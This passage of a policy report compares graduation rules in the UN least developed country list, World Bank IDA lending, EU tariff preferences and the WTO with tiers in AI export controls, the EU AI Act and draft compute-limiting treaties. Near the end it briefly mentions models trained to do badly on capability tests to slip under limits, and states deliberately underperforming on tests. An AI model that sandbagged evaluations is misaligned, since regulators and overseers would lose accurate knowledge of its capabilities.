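| Solomon Islands | Civil unrest and natural disasters | Three years | Due to leave in December 2027 |
| Bangladesh | Nine external and domestic shocks | Three years | Due to leave in November 2029 |
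| Nepal | Conflict in West Asia, weak growth, slow preparation | Three years | Due to leave in November 2029 |
| Kiribati | Exposure to climate change and other shocks | Open-ended, since 2018 | No exit date |
| Tuvalu | Exposure to climate change and other shocks | Open-ended, since 2012 | No exit date |

The Maldives had the simplest case for staying because its reason was plainly real. The Assembly decided on the country's exit on 20 December 2004, and the Indian Ocean tsunami struck six days later. A joint assessment by the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the UN put the damage at 62 per cent of GDP.

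Angola's extension was more political. Angola had qualified for graduation on income alone, mostly from oil, so it lost the basis for graduating when the oil price fell. The usual procedure was complete by then, and Angola appealed directly to the General Assembly, where it won an extension with Portugal's help, Prothom Alo reports. It needed diplomatic support to get a hearing, but the fall in its income was real and lasting. The WTO no longer counts Angola among the countries on the path to graduation.

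The Assembly acted on expert advice in the case of Solomon Islands. The CDP found that the country needed a longer preparatory period because shocks had severely disrupted its graduation, according to the United Nations' *GA resolution on postponement of Solomon Islands graduation from the LDC category*. For Bangladesh, the CDP agreed that a delay was appropriate but advised a shorter one.

Kiribati and Tuvalu have a different argument, because rising seas are a lasting threat and three more years would not make either country less exposed. Their governments are in effect objecting to the rule that lets a country graduate on income and human assets while it is still highly vulnerable. The objection is serious, but the Council has responded by postponing its decisions, which leaves the rule unchanged and both countries on the list.

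Delays can also happen before the CDP makes a recommendation. Nepal was eligible in 2015 and 2018 but put off its graduation after the 2015 earthquake. By 2029, it will have stayed in the least developed country category for 11 years since 2018, when it could first have received a recommendation. The CDP also deferred Myanmar's case after the 2021 military coup.

### Leaving on time

Laos is the best comparison for Bangladesh and Nepal. The same resolution gave all three countries five years to prepare for graduation, and all three went through the same pandemic and rise in fuel prices. Laos graduated on 24 November 2026 as planned, although its finances were hardly better, with a credit rating of CCC+. External shocks alone therefore cannot explain why Bangladesh and Nepal did not graduate then.

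Bhutan also graduated on schedule, in December 2023, although it had closed its borders to tourists for more than two years during the pandemic. Much of its trade is with India under a bilateral agreement that does not depend on LDC status, so it had little to lose by graduating.

Both the size of a shock and the value of the benefits at stake seem to affect whether a country asks for a delay. The Maldives, Samoa and Vanuatu depended far less on trade preferences than Bangladesh does, yet all three asked for more time after a disaster. This suggests that the shock is not just an excuse given by countries with a lot to lose. Nine delays and a few punctual exits are too few to separate the two effects.

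### China and the IBRD threshold

IBRD also has an income threshold for graduation, which was $7,855 per person in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026. Crossing it only starts a discussion, with no deadline, between the Bank and the government about whether the country can borrow on reasonable terms elsewhere and has built the institutions it needs.

China has been above the threshold for about a decade, and by 2024 its income was more than $13,000 per person. It graduated from IDA in 1999 and is now a donor. Yet it was still eligible for IBRD loans in 2025, as were Chile, Poland and Uruguay, which the Bank classes as high-income.

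The United States has pressed the World Bank for years to stop lending to China. In April 2025, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that nothing justified continued lending to countries that met the criteria for graduation. China can borrow cheaply on its own markets and lends large sums to other governments, so it is hard to argue that China needs the Bank's money.

The Bank has its own reasons to keep lending to countries that are supposed to graduate. China repays reliably and at a higher interest rate than IBRD pays to borrow, so lending to it supports the Bank's income, part of which goes to IDA. The loans also give the Bank some say in Chinese projects on pollution and climate. When a lender profits from such a borrower, neither side has much reason to conclude graduation talks.

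Shareholders have reduced IBRD lending to China instead of ending it. As part of a capital increase in 2018, they agreed to charge richer borrowers more and to direct a larger share of new loans to countries below the threshold. Lending to China fell from about $2.4 billion in the 2017 fiscal year to roughly $1 billion or less a year by the mid-2020s. A gradual decline avoids a sudden loss of loans and a public dispute over China's status, but it also lets China stay eligible indefinitely.

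### Developing by declaration at the WTO

Each WTO member declares for itself whether it is a developing country. Other members can challenge its use of a particular provision, but no rule removes it from the category once it grows rich. The status can bring longer deadlines and smaller commitments in negotiations.

In 2019 the United States proposed to deny special treatment in future negotiations to any member that met one of four tests:

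- membership of the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, or an application to join it
- membership of the G20
- high-income status at the World Bank
- at least 0.5 per cent of world goods trade

WTO members never adopted the proposal. But in July 2019, President Trump gave negotiators 90 days to make progress and threatened to stop treating some self-declared developing countries as developing. South Korea met all four tests. On 25 October 2019, as the deadline passed, it announced that it would no longer seek special treatment in future negotiations. It kept its existing benefits, which mattered to its farmers because they included protection for rice through a 513 per cent tariff.

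China followed on 23 September 2025, when Premier Li Qiang said it would not seek new special treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. It too kept its existing rights, and it still describes itself as a developing country. Neither government fully graduated, since each gave up a claim to future benefits but kept its developing-country status.

Both were under American pressure, which suggests that voluntary exit depends on how much other states will demand. But letting a country keep its existing benefits also makes leaving much easier. Announcing an immediate cut in the rice tariff would have been far harder for South Korean ministers than promising not to seek similar protection in a future round of talks.

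### Telling a shock from a successful campaign

A shock justifies a delay if it destroyed something the country needed for its exit, and if the delay is just long enough to repair the damage. The Maldives clearly meets the first condition. Bangladesh partly meets it, because political upheaval and an energy crisis took time and money away from its preparations, but its weak banks and low tax revenue long predated both.

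The length of the delays is harder to defend. The Assembly granted a three-year delay after each of four shocks, a tsunami, a cyclone, an oil slump and a change of government, which are unlikely to have all needed exactly the same recovery time. Three years is the standard preparatory period and the interval between the CDP's reviews, so the figure probably comes more from habit than from any estimate of the damage. Using the same figure each time saves small countries from bargaining over every month, but it also means that observers cannot tell from the length of an extension how serious the Assembly thought the shock was.

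Lobbying by itself does not show that a delay was unjustified, since exporters who face real losses have good reason to lobby. In both Bangladesh and Nepal, business pressure and genuine crises favoured delay, and no published document shows which was decisive. Outsiders can at least compare the CDP's expert assessment with the outcome. On that comparison, Bangladesh had a reasonable case for some extra time, and the part of the extension beyond what the CDP favoured owes more to precedent and diplomacy.

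A third request from Bangladesh for more time would be easier to judge. If it comes in 2029 without a new disaster, and the country's banks and tax revenue are no stronger, it will be hard to attribute to the shocks of 2026.

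## What happens when a graduate falls back?

A former IDA borrower that loses its creditworthiness can regain access to IDA, a process the World Bank calls reverse graduation. The World Bank reported that 46 countries had graduated by November 2023 and 13 of them (28 per cent) had returned. Under the EU's tariff scheme, a country whose income falls should also be able to recover its preferences. A former least developed country would have to qualify for the UN list again, and none has done so.

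### Thirteen returns to IDA

The income figures below are GNI per capita around the time of each return, next to the IDA cut-off that then applied.

| Country | Fiscal year of return | Main cause | Income / cut-off | Returned as | Status in FY24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1989 | Lower oil prices | $370 / $580 | Blend | Blend |
| Egypt | 1991 | Gulf crisis, domestic policies, lower oil prices | $630 / $700 | Blend | Graduated again in FY99 |
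| Honduras | 1991 | Devaluation | $483 / $700 | IDA-only | Gap |
| Nicaragua | 1991 | Economic imbalances | No figure / $700 | IDA-only | Gap |
| Philippines | 1991 | Devaluation, Gulf crisis | $645 / $700 | Blend | Graduated again in FY93 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 1992 | Recession | $730 / $740 | Blend | Gap |
| Zimbabwe | 1992 | Economic mismanagement | $650 / $740 | Blend | Blend, no lending |
| Cameroon | 1994 | Recession, devaluation | $780 / $835 | IDA-only | Blend |
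| Republic of Congo | 1994 | Recession, lower oil prices | $805 / $835 | IDA-only | Blend |
| Indonesia | 1999 | Asian financial crisis | $770 / $925 | Blend | Graduated again in FY08 |
| Papua New Guinea | 2003 | Trade shock, drought | $760 / $885 | Blend | Blend |
| Syria | 2017 | Civil war | $1,153 / $1,185 | IDA-only | IDA-only, no lending |
| Sri Lanka | 2023 | Debt crisis | $3,820 / $1,255 | Gap | Gap |

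Nine of the 13 returned between FY89 and FY94. (The Bank gives their share as more than 70 per cent, but nine out of 13 is 69 per cent.) The list leaves out Fiji, the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Uzbekistan because they had never graduated. They joined the Bank as IBRD borrowers and gained access to IDA later.

The Center for Global Development counts only 35 graduates, presumably because it excludes the ten countries that fell back and have not graduated again. Excluding them would leave 36, one more than the Center counts.

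Most of the countries that returned had serious debt problems. Of the 12 that came back before Sri Lanka, nine restructured their foreign debt, and five of those received relief under international programmes for heavily indebted poor countries. Regaining eligibility did not always bring money. Zimbabwe and Syria were behind on payments to the Bank, which has not lent to Zimbabwe since 2000.

All three countries that graduated a second time had returned to IDA as blend countries, with some access to IBRD lending. None of the six that returned without that access had graduated again by 2023. Those six had probably suffered deeper crises, so the difference does not prove that keeping some IBRD lending speeds recovery.

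When Indonesia returned to borrowing from the International Development Association (IDA), IDA agreed to lend it only modest amounts for a limited time, according to *IDA Eligibility, Terms and Graduation Policies* (2001). From fiscal years 1998 to 2000, the country received $256 million in IDA commitments, compared with $3.3 billion from IBRD. In June 2000, the IDA Deputies supported larger amounts, depending on Indonesia's progress with reforms.

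Sri Lanka's return appears to be the latest, as Mathiasen and colleagues, writing in July 2026, mention none after it. Côte d'Ivoire has moved from gap back to blend status, more than thirty years after its return.

### Sri Lanka

Sri Lanka became a blend country in FY12 and an IBRD-only country in FY17. Its growth was already slowing in 2019, before the pandemic cut tourism and remittances, two of its main sources of foreign currency. The country ran short of reserves for essential imports and debt payments. The World Bank also blames political turmoil and policy mistakes. In 2022 the government defaulted on its international bonds and asked its foreign creditors to restructure its debt.

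Donors and borrowers endorsed Sri Lanka's return to IDA on 2 November 2022, and it took effect on 5 December. Sri Lanka's income was about three times the usual cut-off, whereas every earlier returning country whose income is known had been below it. The Bank justified the exception by noting that countries were now graduating at incomes well above the cut-off. It also expected Sri Lanka's income to fall below what it had been when the country graduated.

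Sri Lanka's return to IDA made new loans much cheaper, which the World Bank (2022) expected to ease the pressure of debt payments. IDA also cancelled the accelerated repayments on the country's old credits, so the government did not have to make them during a debt crisis.

Sri Lanka got cheaper financing but had fewer places to borrow. It cannot take new IBRD loans until it regains creditworthiness, according to IFC, the World Bank Group's private-sector arm. In June 2023, the World Bank's active projects in the country included $1.17 billion from IDA and $1.09 billion from IBRD.

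Sri Lanka has since begun to recover. On 1 July 2026 the World Bank (2026) approved $150 million to support investment and jobs, after earlier programmes focused on stabilising the economy. The same month, the Bank moved Sri Lanka into the upper-middle-income group.

It will be hard to judge when Sri Lanka is ready to leave IDA again, because its recent bonds make its access to private lenders look better than it probably is. Mathiasen and colleagues count seven international bonds, worth $10.4 billion, that it has issued since 2020. Sri Lanka probably issued most of them to replace bonds on which it had defaulted, since their average interest rate is only 3.3 per cent, far too low for ordinary new lending to a government rated CCC+. Even under the stricter exit tests that Mathiasen and colleagues propose, it would stay in IDA for now and take more of its loans from IBRD.

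### A framework for later cases

After Sri Lanka's return, donors and borrowers asked the Bank for clearer rules. Management proposed a framework for deep and lasting crises that covers every IBRD borrower, including those that have never been in IDA.

To move from IBRD to IDA, a country must have lost all or most of its creditworthiness for IBRD loans and be unable to borrow what it needs from IBRD or private lenders. The Bank then compares its income per person with the average for gap and blend countries, excluding small states. In FY24 that average was $2,226, while IDA's income cut-off was $1,315. Including small states would have raised the average to $3,698. The Bank also considers the country's expected growth and, if it had graduated from IDA before, how its income compares with its income when it graduated.

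Four other factors count: poverty and social conditions, exposure to shocks, the quality of public institutions, and commitment to reform, which a government may have to show through an IMF programme. A country that passes the two main tests gets a full review but does not return automatically.

Sri Lanka itself would have failed the income comparison, because its income of $3,820 was 72 per cent above the FY24 average. The Bank treats the average as a guide and could make another exception. That flexibility helps a country in Sri Lanka's position, but a government in crisis cannot be sure beforehand whether its income will disqualify it.

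The average also depends on which countries are still in IDA. If a relatively rich gap country such as Kosovo graduated, the average would fall and returning would become harder for other countries. Reforms that speed up graduation could therefore make it harder to return unless the Bank also changed the benchmark.

Unlike the UN's LDC list, IDA would let countries in at a higher income than the one at which they start to leave. In FY24, a country with an income of $1,800 per person was rich enough to start leaving IDA but poor enough to return. The creditworthiness test should prevent rapid switching, since a country normally completes its exit only when it can borrow elsewhere and returns only if it loses that access.

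According to the World Bank, representatives of IDA's donors and borrowers agreed in Zanzibar in December 2023 to adopt the framework. This agreement was not a vote by the Bank's board. Mathiasen and colleagues name no graduate that has returned under the framework.

### Temporary access

For a shorter crisis, IDA can lend to an IBRD country for a limited time without changing the country's status. The Bank describes this as rare. In the 20 years to 2023, it approved such lending for six countries: Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon, Moldova, Mongolia and Ukraine. Iraq received it in 2003 after its oil industry was disrupted. Jordan and Lebanon received it in 2019 because they were hosting large numbers of Syrian refugees.

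Moldova and Mongolia graduated at the end of FY20, a few months into the COVID-19 pandemic. IDA gave both countries temporary help instead of reversing their graduation. Moldova received more help to cope with refugees after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Neither country is among the 13 returns. Counting both would raise the return rate from 28 to 33 per cent.

Temporary access gives the Bank time to find out whether the damage will last, and it is easier to end than a full return. But donors decide each case separately, so a graduate cannot count on it. In Zanzibar, several participants urged the Bank to explore ways to offer temporary access so that countries could recover quickly from a shock.

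### Regaining EU preferences

Sri Lanka is back in IDA because it cannot borrow from IBRD, yet it could lose its EU preferences in 2030 because its income is rising. The EU looks only at income groups, so a new debt crisis would help Sri Lanka keep or regain those preferences only if it also pushed the country into a lower group.

One year in a lower group breaks the three-year sequence that leads to exclusion, so a country that had lost standard GSP should qualify again at the next yearly review, unless a trade agreement or another rule excludes it. In the preamble to its 2026 regulation, the EU accepts that a country's needs can change and says standard GSP must be adjustable, which supports re-entry but sets no date for it.

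A former GSP+ country would at first recover only some of its lost tariff preferences, because its exporters would pay standard GSP duties until the Commission approved a new GSP+ application.

For a group of products, such as Indian leather, regaining preferences is more routine because the Commission reviews product groups every three years. Suppose a country supplies 40, 36 and 32 per cent of the textiles that the EU buys from GSP beneficiaries over three successive years. The average is 36 per cent, below the 37 per cent threshold, so the Commission would restore the preference. However, an industry that collapses just after a review could go without the preference for about three more years.

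### Rejoining the LDC list

To rejoin the UN list, a former LDC would have to meet all three entry criteria at a single review, as a new member does. This is unlikely. Bangladesh, for example, would meet the 2024 entry thresholds only if its income fell by 63 per cent from its 2026 level, its human assets score dropped from 79.4 to 60, and its vulnerability score rose from 23.7 to 36.

The UN therefore offers most of its flexibility before a country leaves, by extending the preparatory period. Governments may press so hard for extensions partly because a country that leaves at a bad time has little chance of getting its status back. An easier way back would not necessarily change their behaviour, since countries can return to IDA and many still put off leaving it for decades.

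### Did countries leave IDA too early?

A return rate of 28 per cent could mean that the Bank has often graduated countries too soon. The Bank became more cautious after the returns of the 1990s. Dobronogov, Knack and Wilson (2020) found in *Moving Up the Ladder* that richer, larger and more creditworthy countries were more likely to be graduates throughout the study period. From fiscal year 1999, longer life expectancy, lower poverty, urbanisation and stronger institutions also predicted graduation.

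Returns have become rarer since FY99. The International Development Association counted 31 countries that had graduated by that year, and ten countries had returned by then. About 15 more have graduated since, but only three returns have followed. More careful decisions or better luck may explain the change, and recent graduates have also had less time to fall back.

Some countries returned to IDA so long after graduating that it is hard to call their exits premature. Egypt had been out for ten years, the Philippines for 12 and Indonesia for 19. Nobody who graduated Indonesia in FY80 could have foreseen the Asian financial crisis, and keeping the country in IDA until then would have given it two decades of cheap loans that poorer countries needed. There is a stronger case that Sri Lanka left too early, because it was back within about six years, although few forecasters in 2017 would have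 allowed for a pandemic.

A sensible graduation policy would also produce some returns to IDA. If no graduate ever needed IDA again, the Bank would probably be waiting too long to graduate countries. On this view, a reliable way back makes earlier exit safe, because the Bank can correct a mistake.

The record only partly supports that. The Philippines recovered and left again within three years, but ten of the 13 countries were still in IDA in 2023, seven of them about thirty years or more after their return. A country also has to lose its creditworthiness before it can return to IDA, and by then a debt crisis may have done lasting harm.

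Help can come later still if a government caused its own crisis. In 2001 the International Development Association did not want cheap loans to seem a "reward" for economic mismanagement. It required such governments to return to acceptable policies and keep them for some time before borrowing, though it allowed exceptions. The rule protects money meant for poor countries with better policies, but it delays help for people who had no say in the mistakes.

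The possibility of return is a good reason to graduate a country that can already borrow elsewhere and is exposed mainly to rare shocks. A country whose debts are close to unmanageable would probably have to default before it could return, so the possibility is a poor reason to graduate it.

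## How do AI rules and treaty proposals sort states and models, and is there a way out?

No AI treaty known to be in force in December 2026 sorts states by capability, so states do not yet have a treaty tier to leave. Two regulations, however, have sorted countries or models into classes. A US export rule of January 2025 put every country into one of three groups, but the US government abandoned it that May, shortly before exporters had to comply. The EU's AI Act puts the models trained with the most computing power into a class whose developers have extra duties, wherever they are based.

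Both regulations created restricted tiers, whose members face limits that others do not. Countries often try to stay in favoured tiers such as IDA and the LDC list, but a government or company in a restricted tier will usually want to leave early.

### Calls for a global framework

At the close of a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate their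 risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). These baselines would apply to AI systems, and the reported proposals do not divide countries into classes.

The Paris Call, a declaration of 9 November 2026, assigns duties by role. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and to be able to shut them down, while policy makers promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed. One of them, Sierra Leone, is a least developed country and accepted the same text as Japan and the United Kingdom. A government hardly needs a way out of the declaration, which the French safety group CeSIA complained lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

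### The US Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, sorted countries into three groups in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). A country's group determined how many advanced AI chips it could import.

The trusted group consisted of the United States and 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. The barred group was Macau and 22 countries, listed in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The agency would normally refuse their applications, as it had before. Every other country was in the capped group and could import chips totalling 790 million units of processing power between 2025 and 2027, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips.

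Countries were not grouped by capability. China was barred, but so were Somalia, South Sudan and the Central African Republic, which have almost no AI industry. The barred countries came from an existing US list of arms embargoes, so a country could leave the group only if American foreign policy changed. Capped countries had more options.

| Route | What it required | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
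| Government assurances | Aligning export controls, clean energy and technology security with the United States | A national cap of about 100,000 chips |
| Validation of a company | Passing a US government review of security and ownership | Up to about 320,000 chips per company in each country by 2027, outside the national cap |
| Joining the trusted group | Measures against diversion of technology, and an environment in which firms use AI to advance interests shared with the United States | No national cap |

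The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the conditions for government assurances. None of the three routes depended on a country's level of AI development. A government could improve its position through its conduct and its relations with Washington, much as India could have regained its US tariff preferences by opening its markets.

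The routes also differed in how well a government could predict the result. It could see exactly what it would gain by giving assurances, but the tests for joining the trusted group had no numerical thresholds. By late February 2025 the agency had not listed any country as having given assurances, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Artificial Intelligence Authorization Countries* (2025). That was only six weeks after the rule appeared, too soon to tell much about whether governments would have used the route.

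The national cap would also have become tighter in practice. The agency set company allocations about 12 months behind the largest computing clusters it expected developers to need, and raised them from 633 million units in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. The national cap stayed at 790 million, which was 1.25 times one validated company's allocation at the start but would have been less than a sixth of it by 2027. Even a country that doubled its cap would then have had less than a third of what one validated company could install. The agency promised to review allocations every year but set no national cap beyond 2027.

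The rule never reached that point. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the agency told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would formally rescind and replace it. A change of US administration did more for capped countries than any route in the table.

### An automatic exit for models

The Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy of it. Exporters would need a licence for the weights of a closed model (one whose developer does not publish its weights) if training it had taken at least 10²⁶ operations.

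The control had an exception for closed models less capable than the best model with published weights. The agency reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free to download. As published models improved, older closed models would have left the restricted class automatically. To find out whether a model qualified for the exception, developers could run widely used benchmarks or ask the agency.

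This is the closest thing to a graduation rule in either regulation. The threshold moved with the technology, and a model was no longer controlled once the reason for controlling it had gone. But the exit depended on what other developers published. If a company released very dangerous weights, closed models with similar dangers would have become free to export too. The agency reasonably argued that control would then be pointless, but those models would still be dangerous.

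### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a lower threshold. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission. When it does so, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose systemic risk despite the computing power used. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model stays in the class.

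The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its performance on benchmarks and its number of users. The provider can then ask for a reassessment after six months, and again six months after any refusal, if it gives objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. Article 52 does not give this right to providers whose models entered the class by crossing the compute threshold.

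That gap matters because the compute used to train a model, say 2 × 10²⁵ operations, can never fall below a threshold later, as a country's income can. If the provider's first argument fails, the clearest way out is for the Commission to raise the threshold, which Article 51 allows it to do as technology changes. This would release every model below the new threshold at once, whether or not each had become safer.

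The EU AI Act does not sort countries into tiers, so governments have none to leave. A French developer and a Chinese one face the same threshold if they sell in the EU, regardless of their countries' level of development.

### Treaties that would limit training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until developers can do so safely, which may take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring of those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (an advanced Nvidia chip) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

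These limits would apply to every member, but only the United States and China would initially sit on the council that governs the treaty. They could later admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development, so a country that became more capable might gain a seat. Treaty members could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions. A country at any level of development would improve its position mainly by joining.

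Countries can get out of the draft's limits only collectively, because no country could meet the conditions alone. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, these conditions include an established consensus that there are working methods for aligning superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

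Finke also looked at how nuclear, biological, naval and environmental treaties end. None of the treaties surveyed sets conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. Most instead have rules for members that want to leave early. Finke therefore compared possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. The comparison considered how accurately each condition would show that the risks had fallen, how easily members could verify it, how much freedom it would leave them, and whether earlier treaties offered a successful precedent.

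| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A member cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

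The most accurate condition has little precedent. Its "medium" score for verifiability also seems too high, since Finke calls measuring such progress an open problem. An expert council could make the decision, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent losing control of it.

Finke's solution is to impose the limit first and write the conditions for relaxing it later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member could withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke based the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months, because members would want time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

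At the UN, Bangladesh had to seek an extension to keep its benefits. Under Finke's plan, states that wanted to keep the limits would have to seek one. If an extension needs everyone's agreement, a single opponent could block it, which gives more influence to states that want the limits to end. Finke suggests that the consent of a chosen subset of members might be enough, which would reduce this problem but create a privileged class.

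### Proposals that separate members from outsiders

Several other proposals would sort states by whether they comply. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether a country met AI standards. To be certified, a country would have to restrict its trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If the United States and China both joined, others would have a strong reason to follow, because they could otherwise lose access to the leading suppliers. Adopting the standards would give a country a clear way out of the restricted tier.

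Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). That model is troubling for graduation because the treaty recognises only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so no other country can ever qualify. A chip agreement need not copy that rule, but if it did, it would make permanent the advantage of whoever was ahead on the chosen date.

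Benefit-sharing proposals would create something closer to a favoured tier. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of AI chips. The review of safety agreements argues that sharing AI resources could persuade countries behind the frontier to join a treaty. It cites Dennis and others, who suggest that leading countries might like the idea too, because it could expand their global market share.

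A regional pool would eventually need a rule for when a country had enough computing power of its own to stop using the pool. Otherwise richer members might keep using capacity that poorer ones needed, as has happened with IDA funds. Nobody appears to have published such a rule, or a treaty proposal that would move states between tiers as their AI capability grows. Researchers have given more attention to enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), for example, compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposed agreements.

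### Is a two-tier system technological apartheid?

Critics of unequal technology controls sometimes call them "technological apartheid", echoing "nuclear apartheid", the name Indian officials gave to the nuclear treaty in the 1990s. They argue that countries already ahead write rules that stop others from catching up, then describe the result as safety. Under such rules, a country that did nothing wrong but started late would stay dependent on foreign companies for an important technology.

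UN Secretary-General Guterres has expressed a milder version of this concern without using the word. In Shanghai in July 2026, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies", according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The UN Sustainable Development Group's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility* quotes a warning against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in November that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

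Defenders of controls reply that the limits are based on risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that thieves or hostile governments could copy a stolen model indefinitely, and that some destinations protected technology better than others. Its rule left capped countries free to develop models short of the frontier. It also put no new limits on using the most advanced models over the internet, so a hospital in Kenya could have used an American model without a large data centre in the country.

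The reply is only partly convincing for the Diffusion Rule. One of the rule's stated aims was to maintain American leadership in AI, which is a competitive interest as well as a security one. Large American cloud companies seeking a general authorisation to build abroad would have had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. The test for the trusted group also considered whether firms would advance shared foreign policy interests, which has little to do with the risk of chip theft. Poland and Portugal, both members of the EU and NATO, were in the capped group.

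The reply works better for the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. A ban on large training runs would burden the United States and China most, and they concede that the United States would give up its lead. But the same two countries would initially control the council. Poorer countries could accept that the limits were fair and still object that they had no vote on when to lift them.

### What could a treaty measure?

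A treaty that moved states or models between tiers would need a measure equivalent to income per head in development finance. The main candidates differ in who can observe them and how quickly they become outdated.

| Measure | Who can observe it | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer knows it; outsiders mostly estimate it | Quickly, as algorithms improve |
| Installed chips | Manufacturers, exporters and inspectors, with gaps for smuggled chips | Quickly, as chips and clusters grow |
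| Tested model capability | Anyone with enough access to run good tests | Individual tests date quickly; comparisons with the current frontier last longer |
| National AI indices | Anyone, if the data are public | More slowly, but the data may already be old |

Training compute is an attractive measure because developers budget for it before training starts, so a rule can apply before a dangerous model exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security called compute a reasonable proxy for performance but said it would consider better measures. The thresholds chosen so far differ widely. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, but the model falls below the EU's threshold and far below the American one.

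Better algorithms also let developers get the same performance from less computing power. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train today, three times the EU threshold, would take a third of the threshold in two years. A fixed threshold would then no longer cover a model as capable as one it covers today.

Outsiders cannot yet check training compute reliably. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that chips able to measure and report their own use are not ready for regulators to rely on. Until they are, a government has to trust developers' records, inspect data centres or make estimates.

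Physical chips are easier to find because frontier training needs thousands of them and few companies make them. To find them, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records with power consumption data, inspections, intelligence and whistleblower reports. But counting chips can mislead, because a new chip may have as much processing power as several old ones. The Diffusion Rule avoided that problem by using total processing power instead, but its fixed national cap would still have fallen behind the frontier.

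Testing what a model can do comes closest to measuring the danger. A limit could apply, for example, to models that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks without human help. Finke argues that nobody has yet defined such capabilities well enough to stop developers who want to avoid the limit. A developer could train a model to do badly on the test, and an evaluator might not notice. The Diffusion Rule's comparison with published models would have kept the standard current, but it would not have solved this problem.

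National indices combine measures such as skills, infrastructure and government policy. They might help decide which countries should receive shared computing power, because a country with few engineers and unreliable electricity needs different support from one that lacks only chips. They are poorly suited to setting limits on dangerous AI, because one company can build a frontier model in a country with a low average score. A government can also raise its score by publishing a strategy, without changing what anyone can build.

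Any measure of a state's capability also depends on whose capability is counted. If an American company runs a large data centre in Malaysia, the chips are in Malaysia but the company controls them. The choice between GNI and GDP raises the same question for national income. The Diffusion Rule was based on both where a company had its headquarters and where its chips were located. A treaty based only on location could push Malaysia into a higher tier because of computers that its own government and companies could not use.

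## Which graduation rules would work in an AI treaty?

The rules for leaving IDA, tariff schemes and the LDC list would be most useful in an AI treaty that gave weaker states computing power and withdrew it as they caught up. They offer much less guidance for a treaty that limited what states could build. The only binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention, opened for signature in 2024 and sets no thresholds based on what general-purpose models can do, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Any lesson for a tiered treaty is therefore an inference from other fields.

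### Favoured and restricted tiers

Governments that stood to lose benefits by leaving a favoured tier have asked the UN for more time, gone years without requesting the credit assessment that leads out of IDA and, in a few cases, perhaps understated their incomes. If an AI treaty supplied free computing power to states below a capability threshold, a government near that threshold would have similar reasons to hide a data centre or deliberately do badly on a test.

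A state gains by leaving a restricted tier, so it has reason to exaggerate how safe its models are. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing a limit, regardless of the condition's purpose. Others may try to keep the limit in place after it stops being useful. For example, if the limit could end only after a period without AI incidents, someone could cause an incident on purpose to prolong it.

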